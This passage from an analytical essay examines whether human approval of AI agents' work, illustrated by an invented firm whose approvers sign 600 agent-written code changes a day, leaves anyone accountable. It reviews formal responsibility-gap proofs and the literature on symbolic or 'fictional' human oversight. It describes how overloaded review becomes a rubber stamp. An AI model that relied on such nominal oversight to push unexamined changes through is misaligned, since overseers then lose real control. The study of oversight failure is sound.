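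Suppose Larkfield's approvers insist on spending 30 minutes on each change. They approve 120 a day, and the other 480 wait. After 20 working days, 9,600 changes are waiting, but someone has understood every change that went live. Larkfield has a backlog, like the one at its help desk, but no vacuum. Romanchuk and Bondar's *AI Space Physics* (2026), which followed in March, also models overload as a backlog that delays inspection, and doesn't mention ritual approval there.

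A backlog creates an accountability vacuum only if approvers sign off on decisions they haven't understood. In the January argument, they do so because of an organisational incentive to favour throughput over depth. Limited human attention explains why approvers don't understand everything they review, but it takes an incentive to explain why they approve it anyway.

Romanchuk and Bondar define capacity by what an approver can do in the time available, so it depends on the same pressure. Even at 600 changes a day, the approver could have spent half an hour on the overtime change, or on any other change she picked, though not on all of them. She lacked capacity for the overtime change only if a deadline, a quota or an impatient manager held her to six minutes.

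Larkfield also controls its agents' output. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a similar argument but limits it to institutions such as patent offices and courts, where outsiders can submit as much as they like. The argument does not cover a hospital with a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload and supervision may keep pace. Larkfield is more like the hospital, since nobody else can start its agents.

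Individual sign-off is also often a choice. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) compares the human approvals that coding platforms require with those that customers can configure. Some platforms don't let an agent approve or merge a change in certain settings. Cursor, a coding product, has a feature that automatically approves low-risk changes, and the customer sets the risk limit. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, notes that large organisations already avoid testing every change separately before it is merged, either by testing afterwards or by building pending changes together. Testing changes together doesn't make anyone the owner of the batch, but a firm that can do it could also appoint an owner. The reasons so many firms still require individual approval therefore have to do with their goals.

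High volume is also not necessary for a vacuum. *EAIR* (2026), which classifies risks in companies' multi-agent systems, describes a "verification vacuum" in which a required check has no clear owner. Each participant's records list someone else as responsible, and nobody carries out the check, but the case may still be signed off and closed. This could happen at a firm that makes only five changes a day.

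### Is there a threshold, and is the collapse sudden?

Romanchuk and Bondar say that the existence of the threshold *τ* is structural, because for any fixed *H* some value of *G* will make *G*/*H* exceed it. This shows that a firm could cross the threshold if there is one, but not that there is one. They could add that nobody understands a payroll change in a second, so enough changes will leave approvers too little time for each. But this assumes that approvers divide their time equally.

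| Changes a day | Minutes for each, if shared equally | Changes understood, if shared equally | Changes understood, if approvers read up to 120 properly and sign the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 121 | 29.75 | 0 | 120 |
| 240 | 15 | 0 | 120 |
| 600 | 6 | 0 | 120 |

Approvers who have time to understand 120 changes will understand none if they divide that time equally among 121. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a collapse of this kind, which they call a phase transition. If approvers concentrate on some of the changes instead, the share that nobody understands rises smoothly, from under 1 per cent at 121 changes to half at 240 and 80 per cent at 600. The collapse also depends on treating understanding as all or nothing, although an approver who has 29 minutes for a 30-minute change has probably grasped most of it.

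Other models of overloaded reviewers assume that reliability declines gradually. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and slightly less reliable with each one after that. In the simulation, sending every action to this reviewer lets more dangerous actions through than sending only those that look riskiest. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners search less thoroughly when a promotion cuts their time for each application.

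Most of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument would hold even if the decline were gradual. When volume is five times review capacity, four out of five changes still go live without anyone having understood them. But they would have to give up the claim that review can't be partly preserved. If Larkfield's approvers can choose which 120 changes to read, their choice matters a good deal.

### Hiring, better tools and sampling

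Larkfield would need 50 approvers to give each of 600 changes half an hour. It would need 25 if it had tools that halved the time needed to understand a change. Neither number is impossible for a software company, but both would double if Larkfield doubled its agents' output.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that more training or better tools may move *τ*, but as long as capacity is bounded and each decision needs its own approval, some volume will overwhelm the approvers. Naito calculates that if the load grows by a fraction *g* each year and review capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying that capacity by *k* postpones overload by ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30 per cent growth, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years. To prevent overload permanently, capacity must keep growing as fast as the load. Stanford Law School proposes measuring this with "accountability elasticity", which is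 how far a firm's ability to explain, stop and correct decisions grows with its use of AI.

The reply is correct that some volume of decisions would exceed any fixed review capacity, but this doesn't tell us whether a firm's current volume is near that limit. The reply answers a manager who expects one round of hiring to solve the problem while the agents' output keeps growing. It doesn't show that a firm with stable output and enough approvers has a vacuum.

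Some tools may also encourage people to check more carefully, as well as helping them read faster. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people engage more with checking when it takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more obvious. A tool that shows an approver whose wages a change would alter might therefore lead her to examine details she could skip if she saw only a green tick.

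*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people stop checking individual changes and instead approve the decisions and contracts that software checks each change against, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. The paper labels the proposal as opinion, but it fits Larkfield's problem well. A payroll specialist could read a one-page rule on overtime, notice that it omits night shifts and correct it before any agent changes the code.

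Larkfield could also sort its changes by risk. Suppose 60 of the 600 affect wages, tax or bank details, and each takes 45 minutes to understand. These need 2,700 minutes, and the approvers can spend the remaining 900 reading a random 30 of the other 540 at the usual half-hour each. If 5 per cent of the routine changes are faulty and the approvers recognise every fault they read, they will find at least one on about four days in five. If 1 per cent are faulty, they will find at least one on about one day in four. Sampling lets Larkfield estimate how well its agents are doing overall, but it doesn't help anyone understand the 510 routine changes outside the sample.

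Those 510 matter to the argument only if they fall within its scope. If Larkfield can easily undo routine changes before they affect anyone, those changes fall outside what Romanchuk and Bondar claim to cover, leaving only the 60 sensitive changes, which are well within the approvers' capacity. *AI Space Physics* similarly counts ordinary actions towards the review backlog only if they exceed a declared level of risk. But changes can be misclassified. For example, a small edit to how the software rounds hours might look routine and still underpay the night staff.

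Firms also have to say what happens to the changes they select. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about agentic systems and found that only seven clearly described how the system escalates a decision to a person. Escalation is of little use unless it is clear what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence they are given, and whether the agent stops in the meantime.

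### Three ways out

Romanchuk and Bondar's three remedies all have drawbacks. If Larkfield limited its agents to 120 changes a day, each approver could again answer for what she signed, but the firm would lose most of the speed it bought the agents for. Romanchuk and Bondar cite a parallel in high-frequency trading, where regulators introduced circuit breakers after automated trading had outpaced human oversight. A limit also makes the shortage of review capacity visible. Naito proposes capping the time reviewers spend and carrying over unfinished work, so that overload produces a queue people can argue about instead of a hidden decline in review quality.

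A firm can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or for the system, instead of for each change. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) argues that even where software applies the rules, identifiable "Responsibility Anchors" must be accountable for the policies and risk thresholds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for each agent to have a party answerable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

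Larkfield's release owner would not understand all 600 changes either. If the decision in question is still the overtime change, the formal definition gives the same vacuum. The vacuum disappears only if Larkfield treats the release as the decision and asks the owner to understand how often changes fail, what the tests leave out and how quickly the firm can undo a mistake. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the owner takes on aggregate risk. In Bovens's terms this may be enough, since the owner can explain how she ran the release, and her employer or a court can judge whether she ran it well.

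The remaining option is to let the system deploy changes on its own and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the legal frameworks for this are largely undeveloped, and that this option formalises the vacuum instead of removing it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) recommends a similar approach for most changes. Monperrus agrees that human reviewers can't keep up with agents' code and that their review becomes a rubber stamp, but he drops the requirement that a person approve every change. Independent agents would review the code, and people would step in when the agents were unsure, when the risk was high or when the law required a named person to be accountable. Monperrus concedes that models from the same family may share blind spots, and suggests requiring several different models to agree.

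Organisational liability can close an accountability gap even if the vacuum remains, provided that the firm can explain what happened as well as pay for it. An investigator is better placed to explain it than an approver. The approver had six minutes to review the overtime change and had 59 other changes to get through that day, while an investigator can spend a week on it. For that investigation, Larkfield would need to have kept the agent's instructions, the test results and the earlier version of the code.

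## Proofs that some decision structures leave no one responsible

Larkfield's approver could not answer for the overtime change because she had only six minutes to read it. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove that certain ways of making a decision leave nobody responsible even when everyone has all the time they need. They describe the decision as a game, with rules for who can act, when and with what result, and check the possible outcomes against a definition of responsibility. The definitions need as much attention as the proofs, because a reader can accept the mathematics and still reject the definition.

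### Two tests and a polluted river

*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) counts an agent (a person, a firm or a program) as responsible for an outcome if it meets either of two tests. The first, which Naumov calls counterfactual responsibility, is that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. The second, which logicians call "seeing to it", is that the agent took an action that guaranteed the outcome whatever everyone else did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can produce a bad outcome for which nobody meets either test.

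His main example, adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, involves three factories on a river. Factory A has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and B and C have 10 kilograms each. If 15 kilograms or more go into the river at once, the fish die. The factories decide simultaneously whether to dump their pollutant.

Any two factories hold enough to kill the fish, so no factory can save the fish by itself, and none can meet the first test. Only A can meet the second, because its 20 kilograms are enough to kill the fish on their own. If A holds back while B and C both dump, the fish die and nobody is responsible.

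The gap closes if the factories act in turn and each knows what the earlier ones did. Suppose A goes first and holds back. B can then save the fish by also holding back, because C's 10 kilograms are too little to kill them. If B dumps, C can still save them by holding back. If B and C both dump, both are responsible, because each could have prevented the deaths. If the order is B, C, A, then the deaths become certain when C dumps after B, so C alone is responsible.

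| Who dumps | Responsible if all act at once | Responsible in the order A, B, C | Responsible in the order B, C, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or A with one other | A | A | A |
| All three | A | A | C |
| B and C | Nobody | B and C | C |

Having people decide in turn does not always prevent a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of American states where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board goes first and refuses. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused too, and the governor cannot overrule the board. Nobody is therefore responsible for the execution by the first test, though the board is responsible by the second because its refusal ruled out clemency.

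Jiang and Naumov also prove that finding gaps is computationally hard when a logical formula describes the procedure, even if every agent acts only once and in a fixed order. Finding them is easy if someone can draw the whole procedure as a tree of possible moves. Larkfield could probably draw such a tree for its approval rules, but perhaps not for hundreds of agents that pass work to one another.

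### Elected dictatorships

The best-known result uses only the first test. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, consider procedures that end in a yes or a no, and require someone to be responsible for each outcome, good or bad. They call a person a dictator at some point in the procedure if, from there, that person can guarantee whichever outcome they choose. An elected dictatorship is a procedure in which every possible path includes a point where someone is a dictator. They prove that when everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

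In one example, a dean can answer yes, answer no, or pass the question to a committee of three that decides by secret majority vote. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none is ever responsible. The dean could have secured either answer at the start, so she is responsible even when the committee decides.

If someone could have guaranteed either answer, she could have prevented the one that came out, so there is no gap. To prove the converse, we start with a procedure without gaps and follow any path to the first point where anyone can guarantee an answer. Suppose that Anna can guarantee a yes there, but not a no. Nobody else can guarantee a no, because Anna could stop them. If Anna now acts to guarantee a yes, events can lead to a yes without anyone, including Anna, gaining the power to guarantee a no. Nobody could have prevented that yes, so the procedure has a gap, which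 contradicts the assumption. Anna must therefore be able to guarantee a no as well, which makes her a dictator.

The river example shows that not every firm has to choose between a dictator and a gap. In the order B, C, A, when B and C both dump, no factory ever had the power to decide whether the fish lived or died. A could guarantee their death from the start, but nobody could guarantee their survival, so this is not an elected dictatorship. Someone is still responsible for every death, because C meets the second test. Naumov and Tao conclude that anyone who wants to avoid both gaps and dictators must consider other forms of responsibility. They also show that the theorem fails when there are three possible answers instead of two.

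The choice of which outcomes matter can also create or remove a gap. To launch an American Minuteman missile, the President must authorise it and two officers must turn their keys together. Any of the three could have prevented a launch, so Naumov, who looks only at the undesirable outcome, finds no gap. Naumov and Tao also consider the case in which the President orders a retaliatory strike and one officer does not turn his key. None of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone, so by the first test nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate.

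Several agents may be responsible at once, as B and C are in one version of the river. Naumov considers this undesirable too, because each can blame the others. In a companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when agents take turns with full knowledge, only an elected dictatorship can rule out having more than one responsible agent, and with two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. At Larkfield, when a change goes live, a coding agent that could have withheld it and an approver who could have rejected it are both responsible.

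Naumov applies the same first test to the fatal Uber crash of 2018 and finds no gap, since both the driver and the autopilot could have braked. It is not obvious that counting an autopilot as a responsible agent closes a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov say that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

### What the agent has to know

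In 2017 two candidates tied for a seat on Northumberland County Council and drew straws. The loser could have won by pulling the other straw, so he meets the first test, but nobody would blame him. Naumov therefore adds that, when information is incomplete, an agent is responsible only if they also knew which action would prevent the outcome.

This condition weakens the theorem. A procedure has no gap if, on every path, someone at some point knows how to secure each of the two answers. But a procedure can also have no gap when someone knows how to secure only one answer and could secure the other without knowing how.

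Whether Larkfield's approver meets the new condition depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is that a faulty change went live, she is responsible even if she understood little, because she knew that rejecting every change would prevent it. If the outcome is that she made the wrong decision, either by approving a bad change or by rejecting a good one, she is in the same position as the man with the straws. Romanchuk and Bondar would find a responsibility vacuum under both descriptions, because they hold an approver responsible only if she understands the change.

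Naumov suggests that designers could deliberately withhold information from some agents so that fewer of them are responsible. A firm could do the same to ensure that none of its managers is responsible. Under Thompson's rule that deliberate ignorance doesn't excuse anyone, such managers would still be responsible, but the formal condition has no exception for deliberate ignorance.

### Responsibility voids

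The first test also lets people off too easily. Naumov and Tao describe a senate of two members who vote by paper ballot, with the Vice President breaking ties. If both senators vote yes, nobody is responsible for the law under this test, because neither senator could have guaranteed its defeat by voting no. The Vice President might have passed it anyway. That defence is close to "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which Thompson rejects as an excuse.

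In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome when she meets three requirements, even if she could not have prevented it. She must be capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong. Her action must have been a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. And she must have had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to contribute to it.

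Both senators are responsible by this test. So are factories B and C when they kill the fish together, because the two could reach 15 kilograms only if both dumped, and each could have held back. The responsibility gap disappears even though the factories still act at the same moment.

There can still be outcomes for which nobody is responsible, which Braham and van Hees call responsibility voids. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, neither friend knows which the other will choose, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

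Philip Pettit had argued that voids can also arise in committees. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, describes one of Pettit's cases. Three members of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to finance safety measures. They might vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work and whether the staff can afford the cut. If each member says no to a different question, all three oppose the cut, but every question passes two to one and the cut goes through. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible.

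A member who opposed the cut could have voted no on all three questions, but that makes her responsible only if it is reasonable to expect her to vote against her own opinion on two of them. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) had already criticised both Pettit and Thompson for being too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility, and blamed their method.

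The main result of the 2018 paper is that, in a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can prevent voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, an economics department is choosing between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chairman breaks it in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man. For a member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature.

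If Larkfield's approval process fragments responsibility in this way, the night staff may find one person who can answer for the missing test, another who can answer for the vague request, and nobody who can answer for their pay as a whole. This is inconvenient, but it seems much less serious than a void because a court can hear more than one witness.

A broad enough definition of responsibility removes the gaps. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) studies decisions in which agents act in some order, and finds that some outcomes have no responsible agent if we count only agents who could have prevented the outcome or who saw to it. No gaps remain once we also count higher-order responsibility, which is roughly responsibility for the fact that nobody was responsible in the ordinary way.

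### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga claim to prove that if AI agents are autonomous enough, and people and agents influence one another in a loop, no division of responsibility among them can satisfy four minimal conditions.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | An agent gets a share only if its action affected the outcome |
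| Foreseeability bound | An agent's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given its own action and what it knew at the time |
| Non-vacuity | At least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum |
| Completeness | All the shares add up to one |

They measure autonomy in two main ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how often an AI agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how little information the agent's beliefs share with the supervisor's. An agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, so scoring 0.9 on both gives 0.81.

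The loop must include at least one person and one AI agent. In the hospital example, a diagnostic model passes its results to a program that recommends treatment, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model. If people only review what the AI produces and send nothing back to it, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the AI is.

Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and let *c* be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in any such loop. The proof concerns outcomes that only members of the smallest loop can affect.

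1. By Attributability, nobody outside the loop gets a share.
2. By a result that Tibebu and Shemtaga call Lemma 1, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *c*.
3. By the Foreseeability bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *c*, so the total can't exceed *n*(1 − *c*).
4. By Completeness, the total must be one. This is impossible if *n*(1 − *c*) is less than one, which happens when *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

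Suppose Larkfield has a three-member loop of a coding agent, a testing agent and an approver whose decisions the coding agent learns from. The threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the lowest compound autonomy is 0.8, each member's share of the responsibility is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga give their hospital a lowest compound autonomy of 0.175, far below the same threshold. An invented group of trading agents scores 0.621, just below it. If that score rose to 0.700, a tenth of the responsibility could not be assigned to anyone.

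If compound autonomy stays at 0.8, the formula implies that a loop of five members could in principle hold all the responsibility, because five shares of 0.2 add up to one. Larkfield could apparently remove its deficit by routing every change through two more participants. Tibebu and Shemtaga advise organisations to avoid small loops, but anyone who worries about the problem of many hands would expect extra participants to make things worse.

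### Does the proof work?

The proof depends on Lemma 1, the claim that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *c*. In the main text, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a member's knowledge has little mutual information with the outcome, meaning that it does little to reduce uncertainty about the outcome. They conclude from this that the member must give the outcome a low probability.

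This does not follow. Suppose that 95 per cent of the changes from Larkfield's loop go live, and that the approver knows nothing that distinguishes one change from another. Her knowledge carries no information about which changes will go live, but she can still foresee with 95 per cent probability that the next one will. Yet under Lemma 1, her foresight would be zero if compound autonomy were 1.

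The fuller proof in the appendix doesn't repair this step. It treats the share of an AI agent's beliefs that other members can access as the accuracy with which those members can predict its actions. But an agent can reason in ways that nobody else can follow and still do the same thing 95 times out of 100. The proof of a related result about pairs of agents does add the outcome's ordinary frequency to the limit on foresight, but Lemma 1 leaves it out.

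Part of the theorem can still hold for uncommon outcomes. If three members know nothing useful and the outcome happens 30 per cent of the time, each can foresee it with a probability of 0.3. These probabilities add up to 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility stays unassigned. In general, *n* members without any useful information leave some responsibility unassigned if the outcome has a probability below 1/*n*.

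But this fix makes AI irrelevant. If three payroll clerks work without any software, and each knows that the way they work carries a 5 per cent risk of underpaying someone, the Foreseeability bound limits their combined responsibility to at most 0.15 and leaves at least 0.85 unassigned. Under the same bound, a driver who texts at the wheel could bear almost no responsibility for a crash, because most such journeys end safely. Negligence law is stricter, since a reasonable person can foresee a harm without thinking it likely.

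The example of the clerks also casts doubt on the claim that responsibility can always be divided properly below the threshold. To prove that claim, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least one, but the clerks' probabilities add up to 0.15. Low autonomy removes one limit on foresight, but the harm can still be unlikely.

They also claim that no amount of transparency or auditing can solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. This is true almost by definition, because a tool that gives the supervisor better insight into an agent's beliefs lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy on their measure, so the level of autonomy is no longer fixed. Larkfield could still benefit from buying such a tool.

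Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated each system's deficit with the theorem's own formula, so only a programming error could have produced an exception. They say the experiments check the model's internal consistency and don't show that it fits real deployments. Testing that fit would require measuring the autonomy of agents in real firms.

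### Shares that must add up to one

Even with a sound proof of Lemma 1, we could reject Completeness. Thompson thought the damage from the Gulf oil spill, a case without AI agents, exceeded the total blame we could fairly give everyone involved. If the shares need to total only 0.6, the threshold for a loop of three rises to 0.8, and Larkfield's loop just passes.

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. The victim can collect the full sum from any of them, but no more than that in total. Courts use this doctrine to avoid leaving part of a loss unassigned, but they do so by refusing to limit each defendant to a share, and the Foreseeability bound requires that limit. A court that held Larkfield and its AI supplier jointly liable would leave no deficit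 for the night staff.

A complete set of shares may also be of little use. Two of the three members of Larkfield's loop are programs, so 0.4 of the 0.6 that the axioms allow could go to software. No court can make a program explain itself or bear consequences. The hospital is below the threshold but has a similar problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga propose dividing responsibility in proportion to foresight. If the physician and the two programs in the loop foresee the outcome equally well, two-thirds of the responsibility for a patient's death goes to the programs.

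The people who chose the structure bear no responsibility in this model. The theorem takes the loop as given, so the executive who decided to connect the coding agent to the approver's decisions may not appear in the model. If she appears outside the loop, the proof assumes she has no effect on the outcome, so Attributability rules out holding her responsible. In the appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that there are always outcomes outsiders can't affect, because outsiders can't change the rules by which the loop's members act. But an executive who can reconfigure the loop or switch it off can change those rules. An outsider who doesn't change the rules may still affect the outcome by giving the loop an input, such as a customer's unusual request.

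Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if attributability applies to the group instead of its individual members. Bovens's observation that most Western countries accept corporate liability is therefore a fairly direct answer to their theorem. Larkfield as a company can answer for the loop even if no way of dividing responsibility among its members satisfies the axioms.

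They point out that a firm that insists on individual shares and high autonomy can still name a human overseer who had no effect on the outcome, but this breaks the first two axioms. The overseer would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

Naumov and Tao's theorem is the most secure of these results, and it can be useful to a firm that accepts their definition. Larkfield's directors could use it to find the outcomes that nobody had the power to prevent, but it does not show how the firm came to have that structure. Naumov and Tao introduce their dean by remarking that academic administrators like to avoid unpopular decisions by handing them to a committee. A dean might equally delegate because the committee knows more about the subject. The possible moves are the same in both cases, so she is responsible in both under the theorem, and telling the cases apart requires finding out what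 she wanted.

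## The argument from design goals: more decisions and visible human approval

Larkfield wanted to produce many changes and to have a person's name on each. Romanchuk and Bondar mention both goals in passing as reasons why such workflows have spread. We can build on their remark to argue separately that the accountability gap is a predictable result of pursuing both goals at once.

1. Designers and buyers want many more decisions than people could make by themselves.
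2. They also want legitimacy, meaning that regulators, courts, customers or the public accept the decisions as properly made. They try to get it by having a person approve each decision.
3. Reviewers' working hours grow much more slowly than the number of decisions.
4. The time for each decision therefore falls, until reviewers approve decisions they don't understand.
5. Anyone who knew the volume and the staffing could have foreseen this.

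The argument from volume doesn't explain why approvers who need 30 minutes to review a change sign it after six minutes instead of letting a queue build up. Larkfield bought the agents to release more changes, so its managers regard a queue as a failure. The gap was therefore foreseeable, though not necessarily intended.

The argument also assumes that outsiders accept an approval without checking whether the approver understood what they approved. Suppose Larkfield's customers insisted that approvers explain a random selection of the changes they had signed. Larkfield would then have to choose openly between making 600 changes a day and having approvals that its customers accept. Romanchuk and Bondar say that current practice leads to a responsibility vacuum because organisations can avoid making such trade-offs explicit.

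### Can one signature cover a whole release?

Their three remedies look different when we measure them against the two goals.

| Arrangement at Larkfield | Many changes? | Approval that outsiders accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval of 600 changes a day | Yes | Yes, while nobody checks what the approvers understood |
| Agents limited to 120 changes a day | No | Yes |
| Agents release changes by themselves | Yes | No, unless outsiders accept the firm's liability instead |
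| One owner for each release | Yes | Only if outsiders accept one signature for the whole release |

If batch ownership can satisfy both goals, they conflict only when a firm insists on approving decisions one by one. Practice in the pharmaceutical industry suggests that batch ownership can sometimes satisfy both. In the European Union, a named expert, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch of medicine before the manufacturer may release it. She relies on samples and manufacturing records rather than examining every tablet, and the law sets out what she must verify and what training she needs.

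Tablets from the same batch are nearly identical, though, so testing a sample reveals a lot about the rest. Larkfield's changes differ from one another, and a sample of 30 might contain nothing like the overtime change. Batch ownership is also a poor substitute when the person affected wants her own case explained. The owner of a lender's model could tell a rejected applicant how often the model makes mistakes, but not whether it was wrong about her.

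Romanchuk and Bondar add that batch ownership requires new organisational structures. Larkfield would have to persuade customers who are used to seeing a name beside each change that a single name beside the release is at least as good. The single name might well be better, but Larkfield would not have to explain individual approval to these customers.

### Why outsiders accept the signature

A procedure can reassure people without doing its job. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that an organisation's formal structure often reflects what society expects of a proper organisation rather than what the work requires. Firms adopt the expected departments and procedures because this brings them legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. One of their examples is the economic forecast, which helps to justify a plan to investors even if nobody reads or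 believes it. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. An approval at Larkfield can serve the same two purposes.

The expected procedures often get in the way of the work. An organisation would get less done if it enforced them strictly and would lose support if it abandoned them. Meyer and Rowan predict that it will keep the procedures on paper, let the work depart from them and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference. They call this decoupling. Openly admitting that the structure doesn't fit the work would damage the organisation's legitimacy. Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies often cooperate, because they find it easier to take credentials at face value than to inspect the work.

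The article proposes tests of this theory but reports none. Decoupling should be most common where outsiders can't easily judge the product, as with schools, and less common where they can, as with cars. Larkfield is somewhere in between, because a night worker can check her payslip but not whether an approver understood the code. We would therefore expect Larkfield to monitor its payroll errors closely and the quality of its approvals very little.

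The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals and universities, and auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Power called such exercises rituals of verification. An auditor of this sort would be satisfied after confirming that every change at Larkfield had an approval. But Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, also holds that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may support them. Larkfield's log would be much more useful if it recorded how long each approver had the code open.

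In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and linked the American civil rights mandates of the 1960s to the spread of formal procedures for treating employees fairly. The law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, as the podcast Talking About Organizations explains in *Organizations and Law*.

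Many employers adopted policies that appeared to prohibit discrimination but changed little in the workplace, a practice known as symbolic compliance. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, argues that judges then came to treat such policies as evidence of compliance, so employers in effect helped write the law that governed them. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three factors that Edelman thinks encourage this: ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of success, and lawyers or other intermediaries who interpret the rules. A legal duty to provide "meaningful" human oversight of AI is ambiguous and lacks a clear measure of success, and lawyers or other intermediaries will surely be brought in to interpret it.

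Symbolic compliance may already be common in software. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting of 78 people from universities, government and industry. Participants in one session concluded that many organisations' practices don't match their public claims or their audit reports. This was their impression, and they had no count to support it.

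### Forty-one policies on human oversight

Governments also use human approval to make algorithms acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court cases from around the world and sorted them by the role they assign to people.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
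| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A token human may be enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | A vendor's advice that court staff should override its risk scores where appropriate | People often override the wrong scores |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" |

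The numbers don't measure how common each approach is worldwide, because Green didn't draw a random sample. Ten of the documents concern American risk assessment tools that he chose because they were controversial.

He finds, first, that the policies lack empirical support, since most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking that legislators expect of them. He also finds that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe, and shift the blame from the leaders who chose the algorithms to the staff who operate them. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps to decide what support job seekers receive, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere second opinion that staff had to review. In Detroit, after police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police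 chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

These examples show agencies using human review to defend themselves, but not that the defence worked, and Green mentions public protests against government algorithms. So his survey is better evidence that designers seek legitimacy through human approval than that they get it.

Green also finds a conflict that giving reviewers more time wouldn't resolve. Governments want algorithms because they apply rules consistently, and they want human reviewers because people can depart from the rules. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to consult it.

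He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human review works. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject it. This would move the search for legitimacy to a decision the agency makes once, when there is time to examine it, and would make the agency's leaders answer for their choice of algorithm.

### Humanwashing and fictional oversight

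Two position papers from 2026 give names to the appearance of human control. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate how green their products are. They trace the phrase to robotics, where a loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine. A person in that loop can change what the machine does. But in ordinary speech, keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping her informed. Larkfield's approver has the power to reject a change, but she has six minutes to read it, so she is often merely informed of it.

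In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer nominally supervises a system but cannot in practice judge independently. This can occur without humanwashing, since a firm might never advertise its reviewers, or might sincerely believe that they provide real oversight. Neither paper has new data on how common these practices are.

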